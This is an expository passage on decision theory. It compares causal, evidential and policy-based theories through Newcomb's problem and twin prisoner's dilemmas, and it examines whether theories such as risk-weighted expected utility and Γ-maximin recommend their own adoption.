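# Do decision theories recommend their own adoption? How they behave in games against exact copies

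## Decision theories, copies and the prisoner's dilemma

A decision theory is a rule that determines which of an agent's options are permissible, given the agent's beliefs and aims. Philosophers have proposed several such theories, which give the same answer in most everyday choices. The theories give different answers when someone else's behaviour is correlated with the agent's own, although neither influences the other. A skilled predictor can create such a correlation, as can a second agent who reasons just as the first does. The extreme case is a game between an agent and an exact copy of itself.

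The rival theories share most of their concepts and rules. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. The agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing without having studied has a utility of 5 for her, passing after studying 1, failing without having studied −2, and failing after all that work −8. Her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. So she gets:

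- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

She should study, even though not studying *dominates* studying, meaning that it is better however the rest of the world turns out. If she is going to pass, she is better off not having studied (5 against 1), and the same holds if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). Dominance doesn't justify not studying here because passing is not independent of studying. Everybody agrees on that, but "independent" can mean either that the act has no influence on the state of the world or that it is no evidence about that state. Schwarz uses this ambiguity to separate the two best-known decision theories.

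### One formula, two probabilities

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected outcome on the supposition that the agent chooses it. For an act a with possible outcomes o, the two quantities to maximise are:

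- EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)
- CDT: V(a) = Σ P(o ‖ a) × U(o)

The utilities U are the same in both lines. P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(o and a) divided by P(a), which is how confident the agent would be of o on learning that it will do a. P(o ‖ a) is a causal probability, which is how confident the agent is that o would come about if it were to do a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. A first toss of heads is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it has no causal effect on that toss.

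Philosophers have defined the causal probability in more than one way. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if the agent did a, o would happen". Brian Skyrms and Lewis later developed versions without such conditionals, which are easier to apply in games. An act's value is its average utility across the ways K that things outside the agent's control might be, weighted by the agent's credence in each K: V(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a). These credences stay the same whichever act is under consideration. If another player sits in a sealed room, that player's choice is part of K.

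For the student, the two probabilities are equal, since passing is correlated with studying only because studying helps. They differ in cases where an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause. The standard example comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor is right 99% of the time.

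| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT uses conditional probabilities. If utility is proportional to money, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so EDT favours one-boxing. For CDT, let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The choice can't change what is in the box, so p is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

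One-boxers argue from the results, since people like them leave with a million and two-boxers leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options. Schwarz compares this to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but not because of their tickets. He also imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants what is best for the agent. The friend would signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent already knows what the better-informed advice is. Half a century of argument has not brought the two sides much closer, and in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one.

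EDT also has an awkward case. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Schwarz's toy version, smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. EDT then values smoking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining at 0.2 × (−10) = −2. It therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence of cancer. Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence": the gene works through a desire that the agent can feel, and once the agent has noticed the desire, smoking is no further evidence of the gene. This defence is reasonable here, but it is weaker when the agent faces a predictor or a copy, because there may be no inner sign the agent could notice that would make its final choice uninformative.

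### Choosing policies

CDT and EDT both evaluate acts at the moment of choice, with whatever credences the agent has by then. Other theories evaluate policies. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation the agent might find itself in, or, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a mapping from observations to actions. An agent that might see a red light or a green one, and can press a button or leave it alone in either case, has four policies to pick from. A policy-choosing theory maximises

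V(π) = Σ P₀(o | π) × U(o)

where π is a policy and P₀ is the agent's credence from a prior viewpoint, before it has observed which situation it is in. (A causal version would have ‖ in place of the single bar.) The agent then carries out what the best policy prescribes for the situation it meets, even if by that time another act looks better. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the main example.

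Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a function that every copy or accurate model of the agent also computes. When an agent compares two acts, it therefore supposes that all of those outputs change together. It ignores correlations with any other source, such as a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. A follower of FDT therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the problem with the gene.

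### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, who had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners and confessions. Each of two players chooses, without knowing what the other has chosen, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs define the game:

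- T, the temptation, for defecting against a cooperator
- R, the reward, for mutual cooperation
- P, the punishment, for mutual defection
- S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating against a defector

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. From here on, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
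| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting dominates, since it leaves a player better off by 1 whatever the other does. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which is worth 1 to each. They would prefer it even to tossing a coin to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates, which is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 to each.

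When people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, cooperating can benefit them because they can reward and punish each other. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so any reason to cooperate must come from something else. One possible source is the similarity between the players.

An exact copy of an agent has the same decision procedure, the same beliefs and the same form of aims, and it acts identically when it receives identical inputs. Two copies may well act differently if their inputs differ, for example if a coin toss puts them in different roles and each learns its role. A *twin prisoner's dilemma* is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows that the other is an exact copy.

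The important assumption behind the phrase "form of aims" is that each copy cares only about its own payoff. The copies' aims have the same form but conflict, like those of two people who both want the last seat on a train. If the copies instead cared about the sum of the two payoffs, CDT and EDT would both favour cooperating, because it lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, increasing the sum by 1 whatever the other does. An atom-for-atom duplicate of a real person might well feel some loyalty to the original. Assuming that the copies are selfish rules out this loyalty, which could otherwise lead both theories to recommend cooperating.

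### How the twins entered the literature

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) set out to show that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. He acknowledged in a footnote that Nozick's 1969 paper already contained a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In Lewis's version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or decline it, and if he declines, his partner gets a million. Each prisoner therefore gets a million if and only if the other declines, and nothing he does now can affect whether he gets it.

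To turn this into Newcomb's problem, Lewis only had to replace the other prisoner's refusal with a prediction. The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided some process runs whose result could support one. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of the predicament. The most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have since argued that significant differences remain between the puzzles, but the structure Lewis identified is the one that matters for copies.

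Evidential and causal decision theory can recommend different choices even when the replica is a poor one. Lewis calculated that they do so as soon as the replica's average reliability, in the agent's own estimate, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. With the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, a cooperator gives up 1 and the partner's cooperation is worth 2, so r is one half and the threshold is 0.75. An exact copy in the same situation has a reliability of 1, which is above both thresholds. Lewis himself thought it rational to defect however alike the players were.

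Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, took the other side. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column reprinted in the book, he reported sending a one-shot dilemma to twenty friends. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and that choice applied against each of the other nineteen. Each pairing paid both players $3 if they cooperated and $1 if they defected. If their choices differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. He told them to maximise only their own money. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

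Hofstadter argued that valid reasoning leads everyone who follows it to the same conclusion. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If reason alone determines whether to choose C or D, every player will make the same choice, so the only outcomes to compare are all C and all D. He called thinkers *superrational* if they reason this way, count on one another to do so, count on one another to count on it, and so on.

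Fourteen of the twenty defected. They got $43 each and the six cooperators got $15 each. The physicist Sidney Nagel, who defected, gave what amounts to the causal argument that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Of the cooperators, one had flipped a coin and another didn't want to appear in print as a defector. These results count against Hofstadter's premise as applied to his friends, who plainly did not all reason alike, but they leave open what players who really are alike should do. Exact copies reason alike by stipulation, at least when they face the same situation. It is less clear what superrationality requires when their situations differ. According to the entry on superrationality on the forum LessWrong, Hofstadter never published a full theory and worked from particular examples.

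Nozick, Lewis and Hofstadter argued about which act is rational. But adopting a decision theory is also an act with consequences, and a theory need not recommend its own adoption. Some defenders of CDT grant that a person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would do well to become a one-boxer beforehand, but insist that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are there. How well an agent does by following a theory can also depend on which theories the other players follow. We can therefore ask which theory each decision theory recommends adopting, and what happens when every player has adopted the same one.

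## The test of self-recommendation

A decision theory general enough to cover every choice also covers the choice of a decision theory. Brian Skyrms made this point in a 1982 paper on causal decision theory. He imagined an agent about to face a sequence of decision problems, which he called a "world". Choosing a rule for dealing with that sequence is the "world decision problem". Depending on the world, a rule might recommend itself or a conflicting rule, and Skyrms called it *self-recommending* for the worlds in which it recommends itself.

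Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, made the idea more precise. A *comprehensive strategy* is a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it. A decision rule is self-recommending, relative to an agent's present credences and utilities, if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those with the highest value by the rule's own formula, given those credences and utilities.

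Meacham sets aside failures of self-recommendation that are due to the agent's future beliefs, values or willpower. Suppose an agent has seen a coin land heads, and knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. Any sensible rule will now rank "bet on heads, whatever you believe by then" above "follow this rule". The same goes for someone who cares about other people's happiness but expects to care only about money later, and for an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to give in. Meacham considers only agents who expect to keep their utilities, to follow the rule without lapses, and to update by *conditionalisation*, which means that on learning something they adopt the credences they already had conditional on it. He argues that CDT and EDT can each fail even for these agents.

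Philosophers often test a decision theory by comparing its verdicts with their intuitions about cases, but these comparisons often end in stalemate. They also construct series of choices that are certain to leave a theory's followers worse off than they needed to be. For example, maximin tells its followers to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Offered 1 for sure or a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise, a follower takes the 1. The follower also takes 1 for sure over a gamble that pays 3 if it *doesn't* rain and 0 if it does. The follower ends up with 2 in total, but taking both gambles would have paid 3 whatever the weather.

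Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, thinks such examples prove little by themselves. A theory that does badly in one situation may do well enough in others to be worth adopting. Judging it overall requires weighing its performance in some situations against its performance in others, and decision theories disagree about how to do that. Pettigrew therefore weighs each theory's performance by that theory's own standard. When an agent uses a theory to choose among decision theories, the theory is self-recommending if it permits choosing itself and self-undermining if it rules itself out.

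### The choice of a theory as a decision problem

In this higher-order problem, the options are decision theories. Each state specifies which ordinary decision problem d the agent will face and what the rest of the world, w, is like. A theory's utility in a state is the utility, in w, of the option it selects in d.

Suppose someone will offer the agent a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins her match, at a price of either £3 or £6. There are four states, since the player may win or lose at either price. An agent following a theory that selects buying at £3 and refusing at £6 gains £7 or loses £3 in the two low-price states, and neither gains nor loses in the other two. If a theory permits more than one option in some problem, the state must also specify which one the agent would pick.

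### Why expected utility theory passes

Write T(d) for the option that theory T selects in problem d. The expected utility of using T is

V(T) = Σ_d P(d) × [ Σ_w P(w | d) × U(T(d), w) ]

The sum in square brackets is the expected utility of the option T(d), calculated with the credences the agent will have on learning that she faces d. The proof that expected utility theory recommends itself then takes three steps:

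1. In each problem d, expected utility theory selects an option that makes the bracketed sum as large as possible.
2. So in no problem does a rival theory have a larger bracketed sum.
3. Multiplying the sums by the probabilities P(d), which are never negative, and adding them up preserves the inequality. No rival has a higher V.

A rival that selects worse options in problems with a positive total probability has a strictly lower V. Expected utility theory therefore permits using itself and rules out any rival that chooses differently, except in ties and problems of probability zero. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025), the handout for a lecture at Oxford, applies this to delegation. If Verity maximises expected utility, has a credence of 1/3 that the player will win and has no idea what price she will face, she will be happy to delegate her decision only to people who maximise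 expected utility with that same credence.

The proof allows the decision problem to be evidence about the world. If the bookmaker charges more when the player is fit, the agent can learn something about her chances from the price, and P(w | d) reflects that.

### Risk-weighted theories

Some people would rather have a sure 1 than an even chance of 3 or nothing, even if 3 really is worth three times as much to them as 1. Expected utility theory calls this irrational. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* permits it, by letting an agent give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. A *risk function* r turns probabilities into weights. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and the weight of an outcome is

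r(probability of getting at least this much) − r(probability of getting more than this)

If r(x) = x, every weight equals the outcome's probability, and the theory agrees with expected utility theory. If r(x) = x², the agent is risk-averse. When two outcomes are equally likely, the better one has a weight of (1/2)² = 1/4 and the worse one has a weight of 3/4.

Pettigrew's blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* contains a small example in which this theory undermines itself. The agent will face one of two problems, and the world is in one of two states, with all four combinations equally likely. Each pair gives an option's utility in the two states.

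- In the first problem the options are (3, 6) and (2, 8). Their risk-weighted values are ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 6 = 3.75 and ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 8 = 3.5, so the theory selects (3, 6).
- In the second problem the options are (4, 19) and (7, 9). Their values are ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 19 = 7.75 and ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 9 = 7.5, so the theory selects (4, 19).

Before the agent knows which problem she will face, any way of choosing gives her four equally likely outcomes. With r(x) = x² their weights, from worst to best, are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. She can compare four ways of choosing:

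| Choice in each problem | Outcomes, worst to best | Risk-weighted value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 6) and (4, 19) | 3, 4, 6, 19 | 4.875 |
| (3, 6) and (7, 9) | 3, 6, 7, 9 | 5.0625 |
| (2, 8) and (4, 19) | 2, 4, 8, 19 | 4.8125 |
| (2, 8) and (7, 9) | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 5.125 |

The top row is what the theory itself selects, but the best row is the bottom one, which departs from the theory in both problems. This is largely because of the 19. Once the agent knows she faces the second problem, the 19 has a weight of 1/4. Beforehand, it is half as probable. Expected utility theory would therefore halve its weight, but squaring the probability cuts the weight to a quarter of what it was, 1/16, so (4, 19) loses most of its appeal.

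*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025, in *Theory and Decision*) found the same failure in a much wider range of cases than Pettigrew's example. It assumed two states of the world and a choice between two options with unknown utilities, and tested risk functions of the form x^k, with k between 0.5 and 2, for nine credences and 25 distributions over the utilities. Except at k = 1, which is expected utility theory, the theory always ranked some rival above itself, and the rival could be the same theory with a different k. The paper has no general theorem for such distributions. The theory can also pass the test in particular settings. In an example from the Oxford handout, an agent with r(x) = x³ turns down a pair of bets that would together have earned her £1 for certain. But if she was just as likely to face a different, riskier pair, turning down everything was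 still the best way to choose by her own standard.

Pettigrew and colleagues also explain the source of the problem, using an argument based on the economist Maurice Allais's counterexample to expected utility theory. Many people prefer £1m for sure to a lottery with an 89% chance of £1m, a 10% chance of £5m and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of £5m to an 11% chance of £1m. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility, and risk-weighted theory was developed largely to permit both.

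Suppose an investor with these preferences leaves instructions for her stockbroker. There is an 11% chance that the broker will have to choose between Safe, which pays £1m, and Risky, which pays £5m with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If the choice doesn't come up, she gets £1m. Instructing "Safe" therefore gives her £1m for sure, while instructing "Risky" gives her the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing. She prefers to instruct "Safe". If her theory selects Risky when she faces the choice herself, it recommends against its own way of choosing when she instructs the broker.

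If her theory selects Safe instead, change what she gets when the choice doesn't come up from £1m to nothing. Her instructions now amount to an 11% chance of £1m or a 10% chance of £5m, and she prefers to instruct "Risky". Her theory undermines itself either way. (If it is indifferent between Safe and Risky, adding a little money to one of them restores the problem, given some mild extra assumptions.)

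The same construction works against any theory that violates the *independence principle*. Under this principle, if a is better than b, then a gamble that yields a with some probability and c otherwise is better than one that yields b with the same probability and c otherwise. Someone who is unsure which problem they will face is in a gamble of this kind.

### Imprecise credences and maximin

Some philosophers think that an agent with little evidence shouldn't have exact credences. They represent her beliefs with a set of probability functions, the *credal set*, and there are several rules for choosing with such a set. *Γ-maximin* selects the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Pettigrew and colleagues test it with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black and yellow balls in unknown proportions. A fair coin determines which of two problems the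 agent faces, and one ball drawn from the urn determines her payoff in pounds.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First problem, option A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First problem, option B | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Second problem, option C | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Second problem, option D | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Option A has an expected value of £3.33 however many balls are black, while B could be worth as little as £1. Option D is worth £6.67, while C could be worth as little as £4.33. So Γ-maximin selects A and D. But averaged over the coin toss, A and D yield £5 whichever ball comes up, while B and C yield £6. Before the toss, Γ-maximin therefore ranks the plan of choosing B and C above the plan of choosing A and D, the options it selects after the toss.

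*E-admissibility* and *maximality* are more lenient. E-admissibility permits any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the credal set. Maximality forbids an option only if a single alternative is better on every function in the set. Pettigrew's 2023 draft reported that both rules undermine themselves, but it scored them as if the agent chose among the permitted options by something like a coin toss. The 2025 paper reaches the milder verdict that neither rule forbids *all* the ways of following it, because anyone who picks one function from the credal set and maximises expected utility by it in every problem makes only choices that both rules permit.

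E-admissibility forbids some plans even when it permits each choice in them. Suppose an agent's credal set contains just two probabilities for rain, 0.4 and 0.6. She might face a choice between £10 for sure and £20 if it stays dry, or a choice between £10 for sure and £20 if it rains. E-admissibility permits both options in either problem. But it forbids planning to take the sure £10 in both, because that plan is not the best on either probability. The agent therefore has to coordinate her choices across the two problems, even though she will face only one of them. Maximality requires the same coordination under stronger assumptions about her credences over which problem she will face. Pettigrew and colleagues add that the agent often may not toss a coin to choose between permitted options either. Defenders of these rules still need to explain how their view differs in practice from expected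 utility theory with a free choice of credences.

Maximin, which ignores probabilities, passes the test. By its own standard, a theory's value is the lowest utility it could yield in any problem and any state of the world. If a rival had a higher minimum, then in the problem where maximin gets its lowest utility, m, the rival's option would yield more than m in every state. The worst outcome of that option would therefore be better than the worst outcome of the option maximin selected. But maximin selects the option with the best worst outcome, so there can't be such a rival.

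Maximin recommends itself, but hardly anyone concludes that it is correct, since it selects £1 for sure over a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p. The theory that permits every option in every problem also recommends itself, trivially. The test checks coherence, and a coherent theory can still be bad at getting people what they want. Pettigrew uses the test only to eliminate candidates. It is impressive that expected utility theory passes, because it forbids so much.

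### Where the proof stops

The formula for V(T) contains the probabilities P(d) and P(w | d), and neither of them mentions T. The proof needs this. It assumes that adopting one theory rather than another has no bearing on which problems the agent will face or on what the world is like, except through the options she then takes. Without that assumption the value of a theory is

V(T) = Σ_d P(d | T) × [ Σ_w P(w | d, T) × U(T(d), w) ]

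with causal probabilities in place of conditional ones if the agent follows CDT. Selecting the best option in every problem no longer guarantees the highest total, because a rival theory comes with different probabilities.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose the agent adopts a theory, and the predictor then finds out which one and fills the opaque box accordingly, with 99% accuracy. The probability of a full box is 0.99 for a theory that selects one box and 0.01 for a theory that selects both, so the one-boxing theory is worth $979,000 more. If the probability were the same for both theories, the two-boxing theory would be worth $1,000 more.

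Copies have the same effect. If the other player in a prisoner's dilemma will have whatever theory the agent has, then that player's move is part of w and varies with T. A theory that makes both players cooperate then yields 1, and one that makes both defect yields 0, even though defecting dominates. Adopting a theory can also change P(d), for instance if other people offer joint ventures only to those they believe are cooperators.

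Pettigrew's 2023 draft proves its theorem for Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which states are independent of acts, and leaves the causal and evidential versions for future work. The Oxford handout raises the worry that all our theories may be self-undermining once states can depend on acts.

### Can a correct theory forbid its own use?

Pettigrew's main argument against self-undermining theories is a proof by contradiction. Suppose such a theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly the irrational options. Since it forbids its own use, using it is irrational. But it can't be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts about rationality are all true. So no self-undermining theory is correct.

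The test assumes that using a theory takes no time or effort and that the user never makes a mistake. So although a true theory might be too complicated to use, that can't explain why some theories fail the test.

Pettigrew and colleagues also argue that a self-undermining theory gives its followers conflicting advice. The investor's theory selects Risky when she faces the choice and Safe when she writes her instructions. People sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices, as Ulysses did before he sailed past the Sirens, but he expected the song to change what he wanted or how well he reasoned. The investor's desires and reasoning don't change. Pettigrew and colleagues borrow a comparison from David Lewis, who imagined a consumer magazine that nobody could fully trust because it rated a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable.

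The 2025 paper considers several ways out for the defender of a risk-weighted theory:

- *Restrict the theory to ordinary choices.* This looks arbitrary. For every choice between ways of choosing there is an ordinary choice with the same probabilities and utilities, and these theories are supposed to depend on nothing else.
- *Give up conditionalisation.* The investor could change her credence that the company will fail on learning that the choice has come up, even though she regards the two as unrelated. That would remove the conflict, but Pettigrew and colleagues call it "a significant bullet to bite".
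- *Point out that the troublesome credences are peculiar.* The 11% was chosen to cause trouble. This reply has some force, since there is no general theorem, but the calculations with 25 distributions weaken it.

The handout mentions one more reply, "resolute choice", in which the agent uses her theory once, to choose a whole strategy, and then sticks to it even when she would prefer to deviate. This removes the conflict by applying the theory to strategies instead of individual choices. Theories that choose policies, such as UDT, do something similar.

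The weakest part of the main argument is the premise that it can't be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all true. Suppose a billionaire can tell which decision theory people have adopted, and ruins everyone who has adopted the correct one, whichever that is. Any theory that judges options by their outcomes would advise against adopting the correct theory, and the correct theory would be right to do so. A theory's verdicts can therefore all be true even though having a mind that follows them leads to bad outcomes, because other agents can respond to the mind itself.

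Pettigrew and colleagues accept something close to this. They discuss an agent who can pay for a pill that turns her into a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction. Causal decision theorists can recommend the pill and still defend two-boxing. Pettigrew and colleagues treat this as a familiar kind of case, in which the choice of a decision strategy causes the agent to face a better problem later. They tentatively limit the demand for self-recommendation to situations where the choice of strategy has no causal or evidential bearing on which problems arise or on what the options in them are worth. With this limit, the argument still counts against risk-weighted theory and Γ-maximin, but it gives no reason to reject CDT or EDT for what they recommend when predictors or copies are involved.

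### Direct and indirect self-defeat

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes two ways a theory can be self-defeating. A theory is *indirectly* self-defeating if trying to follow it makes people do worse by the theory's own aims. The usual example is egoism. Someone who aims at their own good in everything they do will miss out on love and friendship, and so have a worse life. A theory is *directly* self-defeating if people do worse by its aims even when they follow it successfully. This can happen to a group, as when two self-interested players both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, or to one person over time.

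*Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) gives an example of direct self-defeat in one person. A Russian nobleman is a left-winger at 20 and knows that he will be a right-winger at 60. At 20 he can commit $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he acts on his current preferences each time, he makes both donations and they cancel out. At both ages he would rather make neither donation than both.

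Defenders of an indirectly self-defeating theory usually distinguish a *standard of rightness*, which determines which acts are right or rational, from a *method for deciding*, which is the process people use to choose. The two can differ because deliberation takes effort and can go wrong. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describes how people and institutions adopt rules and presumptions for these reasons, instead of calculating costs and benefits in each case. Following a rule of thumb may satisfy the standard more often than trying to apply the standard directly.

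This distinction doesn't help risk-weighted theory. Pettigrew's test assumes that the theory is used flawlessly, so when the theory fails, its standard is at fault. The failure resembles what Parfit calls direct self-defeat, although Parfit's definition concerns outcomes that are certain to be worse, and Pettigrew's concerns prospects that the theory itself ranks lower.

The distinction does help CDT in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes doesn't cause the opaque box to be empty, so an agent who follows CDT at that moment doesn't make things worse for herself. She misses out on the million because she was already a two-boxer when the predictor examined her. That is closer to indirect self-defeat, and a causal decision theorist can keep CDT as the standard while advising people to become one-boxers before the predictor examines them. Fullhart notes that merely accepting a theory can have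 bad effects, and he leaves indirect self-defeat aside.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two copies who follow CDT both defect, and together they cause each of them to get 0 when each could have had 1. This is direct self-defeat of a group. Fullhart defends this kind, arguing that a directly self-defeating theory can be consistent, guide action and serve as a basis for criticism.

The charge of inconsistency is that such a theory recommends defection to each player but advises the pair against it. Fullhart replies that the two verdicts answer different questions. One player chooses between cooperating and defecting, with the other's move treated as part of the circumstances, while the pair's options are combinations of both players' moves. A theory can therefore rank defecting first for one player and mutual cooperation above mutual defection for the pair without contradicting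 itself. The investor can make the same reply, because her instructions to the broker and her own later choice belong to different sets of options. This clears her theory of contradiction but doesn't explain why her verdict on Safe and Risky should change when neither her aims nor her beliefs about the company have.

But an agent can act on only one of the two verdicts, so a theory that gives both may seem useless as a guide. Fullhart thinks the agent should always follow the verdict on the individual act, because it uses more of what the agent knows. He imagines 100,000 people under a dictatorship whose tracking bracelets fail. If everyone took off their bracelet and revolted, the regime would fall. If anyone holds back, those who took theirs off face torture and execution. The best pattern is for everyone to revolt, but each person knows that somebody will be too afraid to. Acting on the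 best pattern would ignore this fact, which is the most important one about their situation, so each person should keep the bracelet on.

Fullhart reasons the same way about the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection is treating those two outcomes as if they were the options, which he calls untenable because the prisoners act independently. Exact copies are independent only causally. If they receive identical inputs, they can only both cooperate or both defect. In the dictatorship, what each person knows about the others is a reason to expect the good pattern to fail, whereas a player who knows that the other is an exact copy knows that its move will be matched. A follower of CDT can still use Fullhart's defence, since CDT holds fixed whatever the agent can't influence. But a follower of EDT can agree that agents should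 use everything they know and conclude that this player should cooperate.

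## When causal and evidential theory advise switching

CDT and EDT can each recommend switching to a rival theory even when the agent faces no copy. Meacham gives an example for each theory that meets his conditions for a fair test, so forgetfulness, changing values or a weak will can't explain the recommendation.

### EDT and advance information

Meacham's example for EDT is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a variant that comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The first box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second box always contains $1,000. The agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. (Meacham excludes people who would take one box on finding it empty and both on finding it full, since no prediction about them could come true.)

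Once the agent has seen the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. Taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the first box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. But if she compares EDT with the rule "take only the first box, whatever you see" before seeing anything, her choice of rule is still evidence about the boxes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the rule has an expected value of $990,000 and EDT has one of $11,000, the same as one-boxing and two-boxing in the original problem, so EDT recommends adopting the rule instead of EDT.

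If the first box is opaque, EDT recommends one-boxing, so its followers do badly only if they look first. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. EDT recommends paying. If she learns what is in the box, she will take both boxes, and the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque one empty. She pays to stop her later self from making a choice she now thinks is bad.

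Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, compares the transparent boxes to Parfit's more ordinary case. A selfish driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver is very good at detecting lies. Once she is in town, both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money, if she cares only about herself. The driver can see in her face that she won't pay, and leaves her in the desert. While she is still in the desert, both theories would advise her to follow a rule of paying.

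Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a case in which only EDT does badly. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent has to bet on every game, with these payoffs in dollars:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 per game, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −0.7. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win or lose it.

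If she hears that she will win, EDT compares winning $2 on the Red Sox with winning $1 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, it compares losing $1 on the Red Sox with losing $2 on the Yankees. EDT favours the Red Sox either way, so she can expect to lose nine bets and win one, which leaves her $7 down. In Meacham's account, a follower of CDT ignores the announcements because they have no causal bearing on the games. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up. (This assumes that she has no firm expectation about her own bets. If she were sure that she would back the Yankees, hearing "you will lose" would tell her that the Red Sox were going to win.)

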